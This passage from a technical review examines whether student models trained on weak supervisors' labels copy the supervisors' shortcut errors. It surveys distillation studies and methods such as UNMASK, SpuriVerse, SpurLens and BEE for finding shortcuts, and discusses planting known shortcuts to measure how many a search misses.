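When the supervisor's training data and the pool both had the original skew, students still outperformed their supervisors on average in all four datasets. This is encouraging, but a gain doesn't show which of the supervisor's errors a student repeated.

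The ten pairs also share five models, so they aren't ten independent tests. With frozen weights, the students couldn't change their features during training, whereas Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. The experiment depended on knowing the groups in advance, and someone who doesn't yet know the shortcut can't measure either minority share.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

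Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for mismatched shares that doesn't need group labels during training. After ordinary training on weak labels, they keep the part of the pool on which the student is most confident, then retrain the student on it with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. If the student gives the weak label a probability of p, this loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches the usual cross-entropy, −log p. With q = 0.7, a weak label to which the student gives a probability of 1 percent costs 1.4 instead of 4.6, so a confident student has less reason to change its answer to fit that label.

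The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The table shows its average effect on worst-group accuracy, as a percentage of the accuracy without retraining.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor data, skewed pool | Skewed supervisor data, balanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +10.1% | +32.2% |
| BFFHQ | +4.1% | +3.6% |
| BG-COCO | +11.8% | +3.7% |

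On Waterbirds, these improvements were 3.9 and 3.4 percentage points larger than those from the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced.

Selecting confident examples was especially important when a biased supervisor had labeled a balanced pool. On Waterbirds in that setting, retraining on the whole pool instead of only the confident examples reduced worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while replacing the special loss with cross-entropy reduced it by 2.4 points.

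The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and their weak labels were nearly always right. The remedy therefore works partly by removing counterexamples, many of which have wrong labels. Yet in Zhang and Pavlick's experiment, a student trained on a sample without counterexamples learned the overlap rule almost perfectly.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the image students had frozen features and a fairly good classifier before the selection, while the NLI sample tied every label to the shortcut. But they show that confidence-based filtering can be risky. Before using it on language data, an auditor should train students with and without the filter and compare them on the same counterexamples.

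Choosing q and the share of examples to keep is also difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues searched over several values of each, and when they needed validation data, they took it from a balanced gold-labeled set. A developer would need a similar set, even though the retraining itself uses only weak labels.

### Distillation and minority groups

Distillation studies provide indirect evidence because the teacher is generally larger than the student, the reverse of the usual setup, and training often uses gold labels alongside the teacher's outputs. However, these studies have examined minority groups for longer.

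An early study, *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021), found that distillation could raise overall accuracy while harming some subgroups, such as classes with few examples. It traced the harm to teacher errors that the student picked up and amplified. Giving the teacher less influence on subgroups where it was less reliable improved subgroup accuracy and kept the overall benefit.

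A clean diagnostic score for the supervisor doesn't guarantee an unbiased student, either. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) started with teachers already trained to avoid a shortcut. Ordinary distillation on data that contained the shortcut still often produced a biased student, with lower worst-group accuracy than a student trained to avoid the shortcut without a teacher.

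*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The distillation data contained images with added handwritten digits that correlated with the correct class. Students became less accurate as the share of these images rose, and when all images had the digits, some methods did little better than guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's internal layers generally lost less accuracy than those trained to match only its outputs. With half of the images contaminated, one layer-matching method stayed above 90 percent accuracy while others lost up to 20 points. The benefit of closer matching suggests that the students learned the digit shortcut mostly from the data, not from the teacher.

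In the broadest comparison, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) scored teachers, distilled students and students of the same size trained without a teacher. The tests included HANS, Waterbirds, CelebA and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. The comparison covered models of up to five sizes from four families, with ordinary training and eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

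| Comparison | Average difference on ordinary data | Average difference on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Distilled student and student without a teacher | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

The student scored 7.3 points lower than the teacher on counterexamples, but most of that difference probably comes from the student's smaller size rather than from distillation. A student without a teacher scored about the same (second row).

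On images, where the effects were larger than that average, distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data but lowered worst-group accuracy for nearly every combination of model sizes, by up to 7.5 points. A larger teacher didn't reliably produce a more robust student.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often teacher and student gave the same answer. Agreement was usually lower on counterexamples than on ordinary data, though it was sometimes higher for the smallest students. Low agreement on counterexamples is a sign that the student isn't just following its teacher on them. But it doesn't rule out copying, because the student can disagree with the teacher's correct answers and still repeat its errors.

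Using several teachers may help if they have different biases. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) trains a deliberately biased model and compares it with each teacher during distillation. It gives more weight to teachers that would push the student in a different direction from the biased model. An auditor who already has a model that follows the suspected shortcut could weight several weak supervisors the same way, though reweighting can't remove a shortcut that all of them share.

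### Following individual errors

Group accuracy can't show whether student and teacher fail on the same items. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) checks this directly for models that recognize jets from top quarks. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. The researchers trained five students with each of six teachers, for 30 pairs, and also trained each student without a teacher.

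Every model was set to accept half of the true top-quark jets, and the background jets it also accepted were counted as its mistakes. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without the teacher did. This happened even though the distilled students also learned from gold labels, which had a weight of 0.3 in the training loss, against 0.7 for the teacher's predictions.

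Cases where two teachers disagreed provided further evidence. If one teacher accepted a background jet and another rejected it, the first teacher's student was more likely to accept it than the second's. Both students had the same architecture and saw the same data, so the difficulty of the jet can't explain the difference.

An auditor with two possible supervisors could use this design when gold labels for a full control run are too expensive. The auditor trains one student on each supervisor's labels and needs gold labels only for the test items where the supervisors disagree. If each student tends to repeat its own supervisor's errors on those items, the errors come from the labels. The design misses errors that both supervisors make, which could include errors from a shared shortcut.

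Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added, mainly on background jets that the teacher had classified correctly. So a positive figure for copying doesn't mean that the labels did more harm than good.

How closely the students followed their teachers varied. The teacher was wrong about half the time on the top-quark jets where it was least confident, and the student trained without a teacher did better on them. Distillation moved the student toward the teacher's mistakes on these jets. It brought the smallest student, with about a thousand parameters, no closer to its teacher's predictions. This fits Li and Cai's account, in which a student can copy only the errors it can represent.

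*ErrOPD* controls the error by training teachers to end a list one item early in about 20 percent of their answers. The students almost never made this error at the start. The table shows how many percentage points the students' error rates rose under three kinds of training.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Student's own answers, forward KL | Student's own answers, reverse KL |
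|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, the student made the error about as often as the teacher did. Of the three methods, this is the closest to ordinary training on weak labels.

The last two columns are two forms of on-policy distillation. Forward KL moves the student toward the teacher's choice at each point, however unlikely the student was to make it. Reverse KL scales each correction by the probability the student already gives that choice, so it barely reinforces an error the student almost never makes. The protection described earlier for students that train on their own answers therefore applies only to reverse KL. It may also be temporary, since three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error in training runs five times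 as long.

The Qwen3 students seemed not to have the error when tested with greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most likely next token. A student that ends a list early one time in five will usually continue the list under greedy decoding, because continuing is the more likely choice. An auditor should therefore sample several answers per prompt, at the settings users will have.

The planted error occurs at random and doesn't depend on a feature of the input, so it isn't a shortcut. It shows that students can closely copy a teacher's habit, but it doesn't show whether failures on counterexamples would carry over in the same way. *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* tracked naturally occurring errors and found that students could avoid the teacher's specific error and still get the rest of the answer wrong.

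### No comparison across many shortcuts

None of these studies tests whether a supervisor's diagnostic scores predict which errors its student will copy. Zhang and Pavlick examined one family of shortcuts. Liu and colleagues used several datasets and compared average gains and group accuracies, but they did not check whether the shortcuts with the worst supervisor scores also led to the most copied errors. The jet-tagging study counted copied errors without sorting them by shortcut.

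Theory gives some reason to doubt that the prediction would be accurate. Li and Cai simulated groups of supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with its value to a student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly over all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They leave open whether real supervisors behave this way, and they measured overall accuracy, not scores on a test for a particular shortcut.

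A direct test would need many diagnostic sets but few extra training runs, because the researcher could run the same weakly trained students and control students on every set. For each shortcut, the researcher would record the supervisor's error rate on counterexamples, the number of counterexamples in the pool, and the amount of copying. The researcher would then use some of the shortcuts to fit a prediction of copying from the other two measurements, and test that prediction on the remaining shortcuts.

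HANS would be an easy place to start because BERT's accuracy varies so much across the dataset's non-entailment patterns. A researcher could use a BERT supervisor to label training examples for a larger model, then compare how often the larger model copies the supervisor's errors on each pattern. The patterns are closely related, so the researcher would still need to repeat a good result on other kinds of shortcut, such as negation in text or backgrounds in images.

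## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

A supervisor that passes every known test may still follow a shortcut that none of them covers, and data in which that shortcut always works can't reveal it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) states that two causal explanations can fit the same inputs and labels equally well and still disagree about every group where a shortcut misleads. Counterexamples would show which explanation is right, but someone first has to think to look for them.

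An auditor can get a guarantee only for the changes they test. Alavi derives one for edits that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as replacing a background. A validator, which may be a person or a model, accepts or rejects each edit. With 95 percent confidence,

error on edited inputs ≤ (E + a) + largest value of (C + b) / (1 − F)

E is the model's measured error on ordinary inputs, and C is the share of accepted edits of one type that change the model's answer. An expert check gives F, an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that mistakenly changed the correct answer. The terms a and b allow for sampling error.

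Suppose there are three types of edit, 1,000 gold-labeled inputs, 1,000 accepted edits of each type, and 50 expert checks per type that find no mistakes. Then a is 4.5 points, b is 5.1 points and F is 10 percent. If a supervisor errs on 5 percent of ordinary inputs and changes its answer on at most 4 percent of edits, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 20 percent. This assumes that the validator doesn't reject some kinds of input more often than others. The guarantee applies to single edits, not combinations, and doesn't cover shortcuts that the three edits leave unchanged.

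### Removing one shortcut can expose another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced two image sets. UrbanCars has two misleading attributes, and ImageNet-W tests reliance on a watermark, complementing older tests for texture and background. ResNet-50 scored 76.1 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 49.4 percent on ImageNet-W. Across many architectures and training methods, models struggled when several shortcuts were present, and reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

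Alavi explains this effect with a linear model in which a classifier adds up evidence. The intended feature adds to the total, each shortcut either adds to it or subtracts from it, and the classifier is right when the total is above zero. In this hypothetical example, the car itself has a weight of 1, the background 1 and the nearby object 1.5.

| What misleads | Total before correction | Total once the background no longer counts |
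|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Object | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, a matching background compensated for a misleading object. After the correction it no longer does, so the classifier fails on images that it used to classify correctly. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The classifier gets every group right once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so an auditor doesn't have to find every weak shortcut.

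In simulations that edited every training input, 98.4 percent of the predicted losses occurred. When only half of the inputs were edited, the classifier still relied partly on the corrected shortcuts, and 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred. Real networks are less predictable than these simulations. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a correction for several shortcuts at once, leaves open how shortcuts interact but suggests that a weak one may reduce reliance on a strong one.

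An auditor who corrects a supervisor should therefore rerun all the earlier tests, including those where two attributes mislead together. The length penalty that made a student more confident had a similar side effect. However, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead it to unknown ones.

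### UNMASK: patterns written as code

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and then tests whether a given classifier uses them. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
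2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary. Merging duplicates left 172 candidates.
3. A statistical filter looks for patterns that go with a particular label in 70 percent of the examples, and repeats the test on the other 30 percent. It corrects for the number of tests, drops patterns that are too common or predict too little, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
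4. The program collects examples that have the pattern but not the label that usually goes with it. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the intended label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

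The filter measures association by an odds ratio, which must be at least 1.5 for a pattern to pass. Negation words appear in 31.6 percent of hypotheses that contradict their premise and in about 14 percent of the others, so the odds of finding one are 2.86 times as high in a contradiction.

All ten patterns passed the fourth stage. The last stage confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The falls are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

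| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
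| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association in the data but failed the final test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association doesn't prove that a model uses a pattern. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average fall of 7.4 points is larger than the 6.7 points that counted as use in the row above. Because the pattern is rare, the test had only 27 edited pairs. By the paper's calculation, a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect observed. The pattern would be better described as "not confirmed" than "not used".

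The code can also match words too literally. In one example, GPT-4o changed a hypothesis that temples can't take a certain form "because no one knows this construction style" to one that they "cannot" take it because the style "is unknown". The code records the negation as gone, since its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". Edits like this would make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is. Other edits make its reliance on a pattern look larger than it is, because GPT-4o removes several patterns from an example at once and each gets credit for the whole effect.

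On two sets of film reviews, the last stage confirmed none of the patterns it could test (five on one set and eight on the other), and the average falls were below 1 point. The patterns were words such as "terrible" and "brilliant", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative, the classifier should still call it negative, so confirming none of these patterns is the right result. This suggests that the method doesn't flag everything, but it doesn't show that the classifier is free of shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues' linear model treated "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, but UNMASK's ten patterns for the same kind of review included no genre words.

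Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain BERT. In one method, a small model predicts labels from the patterns alone, and the main model learns less from examples the small model gets right. Of the methods that kept most of BERT's ordinary accuracy, this one worked best on the HANS overlap pairs. Two versions of it raised average accuracy on the non-entailment overlap pairs from 9.5 percent to about 55 percent. The three runs of the simpler version scored 37, 51 and 75 percent. All three used the same ten patterns, so the spread comes from training rather than from the search. Patterns from simpler searches gave about 40 percent in single runs, which is too close to the lowest of the three scores to show that UNMASK's patterns are better for retraining.

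The main limitation is that the search can only find patterns that code can check in the text, which excludes topic, writing style and most matters of meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three stages to preference data, they found familiar patterns, such as people rejecting answers of more than 300 words in one subset. In another subset, none of 95 candidates passed, and they note that the search can't show whether the subset had no patterns or only ones that code couldn't express.

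For weak labels, an auditor can run the first three stages on the supervisor's own labels to find patterns that correlate with its answers. The fourth stage needs gold labels, because the supervisor's answers would always match its own labels and no pattern could pass. A full run on MultiNLI cost less than $10, so the gold labels will usually be the larger expense.

### SpuriVerse: starting from errors

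A search can also start from a model's mistakes and look for the shortcuts that caused them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about images in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to look for misleading features that might explain the errors, which left 1,717 candidates. People accepted 194 of these. In one, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella suggests rain.

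For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues kept the case if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 shortcuts.

The early filter was loose because its prompt described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation" before asking GPT-4o for the cause. That may be why people rejected almost nine out of ten of GPT-4o's suggestions. The last filter was also fairly loose, since a gap of 30 points is just three pictures out of ten. A model that was right half the time on both kinds of picture would show such a gap by chance 13 percent of the time. If the errors of three such models were independent, the chance that at least one would show it is 35 percent. Some of the 124 may therefore be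 chance results. Others are ordinary confusions, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, rather than shortcuts.

A search that starts from GPT-4o's errors will miss any shortcut that causes no errors on the benchmark questions or misleads only other models.

Yang, Lee and colleagues then trained two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others held out from training. The table shows accuracy on the original questions for the held-out shortcuts and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

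| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: held-out shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B: held-out shortcuts | Llama 3.2 11B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original questions with shortcuts | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
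| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Qwen's accuracy on unseen shortcuts rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent. Each test split contained only about 25 shortcuts, but a 43-point gain is too large to be chance. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene.

The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. In the generated training pictures, the most prominent clue always suggested the wrong answer. A model that learned to reject answers suggested by such clues would do well on new shortcuts of the same kind but badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The losses of 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama fit this explanation.

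Either way, the result shows that the benefit of training extends to held-out shortcuts. It doesn't show that test coverage extends to unlisted shortcuts, because the experiment didn't check whether a model's score on listed shortcuts predicts its errors on unlisted ones. The held-out shortcuts also came from the same search as the training shortcuts, so the two sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shortcuts the search missed.

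The training may not help a supervisor. If counterexamples make up 5 percent of a label pool and these accuracies carry over, training Qwen on the generated pictures would lower its overall label accuracy from 78.9 to 67.8 percent. The training would raise overall accuracy only if counterexamples made up more than about a quarter of the pool.

### SpurLens: ranking images by a suggested cue

Hosseini and colleagues designed SpurLens to find cues that affect whether a model recognizes an object. GPT-4 suggests 32 objects or backgrounds that often appear with the target, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filters out unsuitable ones. An object detector then scores every image for each remaining cue. For each cue, SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 highest-scoring images and as many of the lowest-scoring, and prompts the tested model in three wordings to state whether the target is present. It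 reports the cue with the largest difference in accuracy between the two groups.

On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0 percent of objects when the cue was present and 67.6 percent when it was absent. Qwen3.5 9B, released in 2026, still showed a gap of 10.5 points. Cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. When the target object was absent, GPT-4o-mini reported it in 11.2 percent of photographs with the cue and 1.4 percent of those without the cue.

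Picking the largest of many measured differences overstates its size, just as picking the worst of several groups overstates how badly a model does on it. If a model recognized 90 percent of objects with or without any cue, the largest of 32 independent differences, each measured on 100 images at each end, would average nearly 9 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance didn't explain them, but the size of the gaps is less certain. Choosing the largest difference on half of the images and measuring it on the other half avoids the problem, as it does for worst-group accuracy.

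The images also differ in more than the cue. Hydrants on streets may be larger or more typical than hydrants in warehouses, and Ravuru and Srivastava criticize SpurLens for not editing the images to separate such differences from the effect of the cue. For a cue that matters, an auditor could follow up with edited images like those described earlier for shelves and products.

Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for precision rather than completeness. Their filters discard cues that are hard for the detector to find, such as sunlight, and cues that are part of the object, such as a laptop's screen. A clean result therefore covers only visible objects and places that GPT-4 suggested and the detector could recognize.

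### Clustering errors, and searching without any

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require anyone to suggest attributes in advance. It represents each image as a vector, so that images with similar content lie close together, and looks for clusters in which the model makes many errors. A person can then inspect each cluster, or "slice", and try to describe what its images have in common. A useful slice must be coherent as well as full of errors, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) explains, because a random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate but no common cause.

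The description still needs to be tested separately. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90 percent of 400 beach photographs, the same as on everything else. Clustering might pick out 50 of the beach photographs, including 35 of the 40 errors. Accuracy in that slice is 30 percent, so "beach" wrongly looks like a serious problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that this often happens and recommends collecting all the examples that fit the description, including those the model gets right.

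Clustering also works only if the sample contains enough errors to form a cluster. A random gold-labeled sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs would contain only about three counterexamples to the overlap rule, too few for any clustering method to detect.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, present a method, BEE, that needs no errors at all. It uses a model that represents images and phrases in the same vector space. For each class, BEE starts a linear classifier at the vector for the class name and trains it on the data. Then it looks for phrases unrelated to the class that the trained weights have moved toward. With w for the weights of a class and m for the vector of a phrase, the score is

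score = w · m − smallest value of w′ · m over all classes

so a phrase scores high if it fits one class much better than some other.

BEE identified "firemen" as a possible shortcut for ImageNet's "fire truck" class. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier correctly labeled all the pictures without firemen. It correctly labeled only 5.3 percent of the pictures with firemen and called 93.4 percent of them fire trucks. On the same pictures, the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-50 fell from 100 percent without firemen to 30.1 percent with them, so the shortcut seems to come from ImageNet itself, where firefighters often appear with fire trucks.

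BEE's advantage is clearest when the data contains no counterexamples. Păduraru and colleagues removed the counterexamples from three training sets, then trained new classifiers with a penalty for associating BEE's phrases with any one class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2 to 57.9 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for a penalty based on random unrelated phrases. It rose from 18.6 to 31.3 percent for online comments, but only from 9.6 to 10.4 percent for CelebA.

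A prompted supervisor has no class weights to inspect, so an auditor could train a linear classifier on its labels and apply BEE to that classifier. A high-scoring phrase would indicate a concept associated with the supervisor's labels, and the auditor could then edit inputs to test whether the supervisor actually uses it. This search would probably miss shortcuts that depend on word order, such as those in HANS, because BEE looks for concepts rather than relations between sentences.

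### Hiding a shortcut from the search

The number of shortcuts a search finds doesn't show how many it missed. An auditor can estimate the misses by planting a shortcut in the data that only the auditor knows about and recording whether the search finds it.

UNMASK's experiments include two tests of roughly this kind. In a set of online comments, annotations mark mentions of eight identities, which can mislead a toxic-language classifier. UNMASK had no access to these annotations.

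| Search | Known shortcuts | Found |
|---|---|---|
| UNMASK on online comments | 8 identities | 6 |
| Single-word statistics on the same comments | 8 identities | 0 |
| UNMASK on MultiNLI | 3 types: word overlap, negation and length | 3 |

UNMASK recovered six of the eight targets, missing "male" and "female". With so few targets, this 75 percent recovery rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 97 percent. The single-word search returned only insults, which are so common in toxic comments that they crowded out everything else.

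The perfect score on MultiNLI is less impressive than it looks. UNMASK's prompt hints at two of the three shortcuts by giving word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may measure. GPT-4o's pretraining data also probably included papers about all three, and it may have included papers about the identity terms too. UNMASK found the same three types with an open-weight model in place of GPT-4o, but the same doubts apply.

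Alavi tested how well the search ranks candidate edits. In simulations with several planted shortcuts, ranking the edits by how much they changed a model's output put the shortcuts in the right order of strength 94 to 98 percent of the time. The candidates already included the right edits, however, so this shows that the ranking works but not that the search can generate those edits. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Alavi's method beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library containing the right edits. When it had to generate its own, it did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but worse than with exact edits.

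Researchers have built a much larger test for error clustering. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses dcbench, a collection of 886 trained image classifiers, each with known weak groups. Some groups involve a misleading correlation, some are rare kinds of image, and some have noisy labels. The usual score is precision at 10. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it by matching each true group to the discovered slice that fits it best, finding the fraction of that slice's top ten images that belong to the group, and averaging this fraction over all the true groups.

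This score is an average over groups, not the share of groups recovered. If the best matches for four groups contain 10, 9, 3 and 1 correct images out of ten, the score is 0.575. An auditor who required at least eight correct images would count two groups as found and two as missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that true recall is hard to define because a search may split one group into several slices or merge several groups into one. The score also uses the best match from the whole list, but an auditor wouldn't know which slice that was.

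Planted shortcuts give a clearer test of a search method, since the researcher controls their form and strength. *DISCO* (2024) adds decoy patterns to the training text at different rates and checks whether its search finds them. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) tests a method for finding shortcuts in image data on datasets with artificial ones, including digits in misleading colors. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) plants a shortcut without any training. It builds a biased smile detector by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow detector to a smile detector's output, then confirms that its method reveals the link.

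An auditor can also plant a shortcut in a supervisor. For NLI, a short program could answer "neutral" whenever the hypothesis mentions a day of the week and pass on the supervisor's answer otherwise. Together, the program and supervisor act as a single labeler with one extra shortcut for the search to find. For a weaker shortcut, the program could override the supervisor in only half of the cases that mention a day. Someone other than the person running the search should choose the shortcuts and include some that the search may handle badly, such as a change of topic or a formal tone.

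The auditor should record which stages of the search each planted shortcut passed. If the search never proposed the shortcut, a different proposal model or prompt might help. If a filter removed it, the thresholds may be too strict or the sample too small. For example, a filter could easily remove a weekday rule that applies to 20 of 5,000 examples.

If a search finds 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, its recovery rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 percent. If the same search also finds nine real shortcuts, dividing 9 by 0.7 gives an estimate of about 13 real shortcuts in total, with a range of roughly 10 to 20. This estimate assumes that real shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, because people can only plant shortcuts they have thought of, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

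The auditor can use the same planted shortcuts to test which errors a student copies. The auditor trains one student on the supervisor's original labels and another on the labels with the planted errors, keeping everything else the same. Any extra weekday errors in the second student, beyond the usual variation between runs, must come from the planted labels. Repeating this with shortcuts of different kinds and strengths would provide part of the missing comparison between what a test detects in a supervisor and what the supervisor's student learns.
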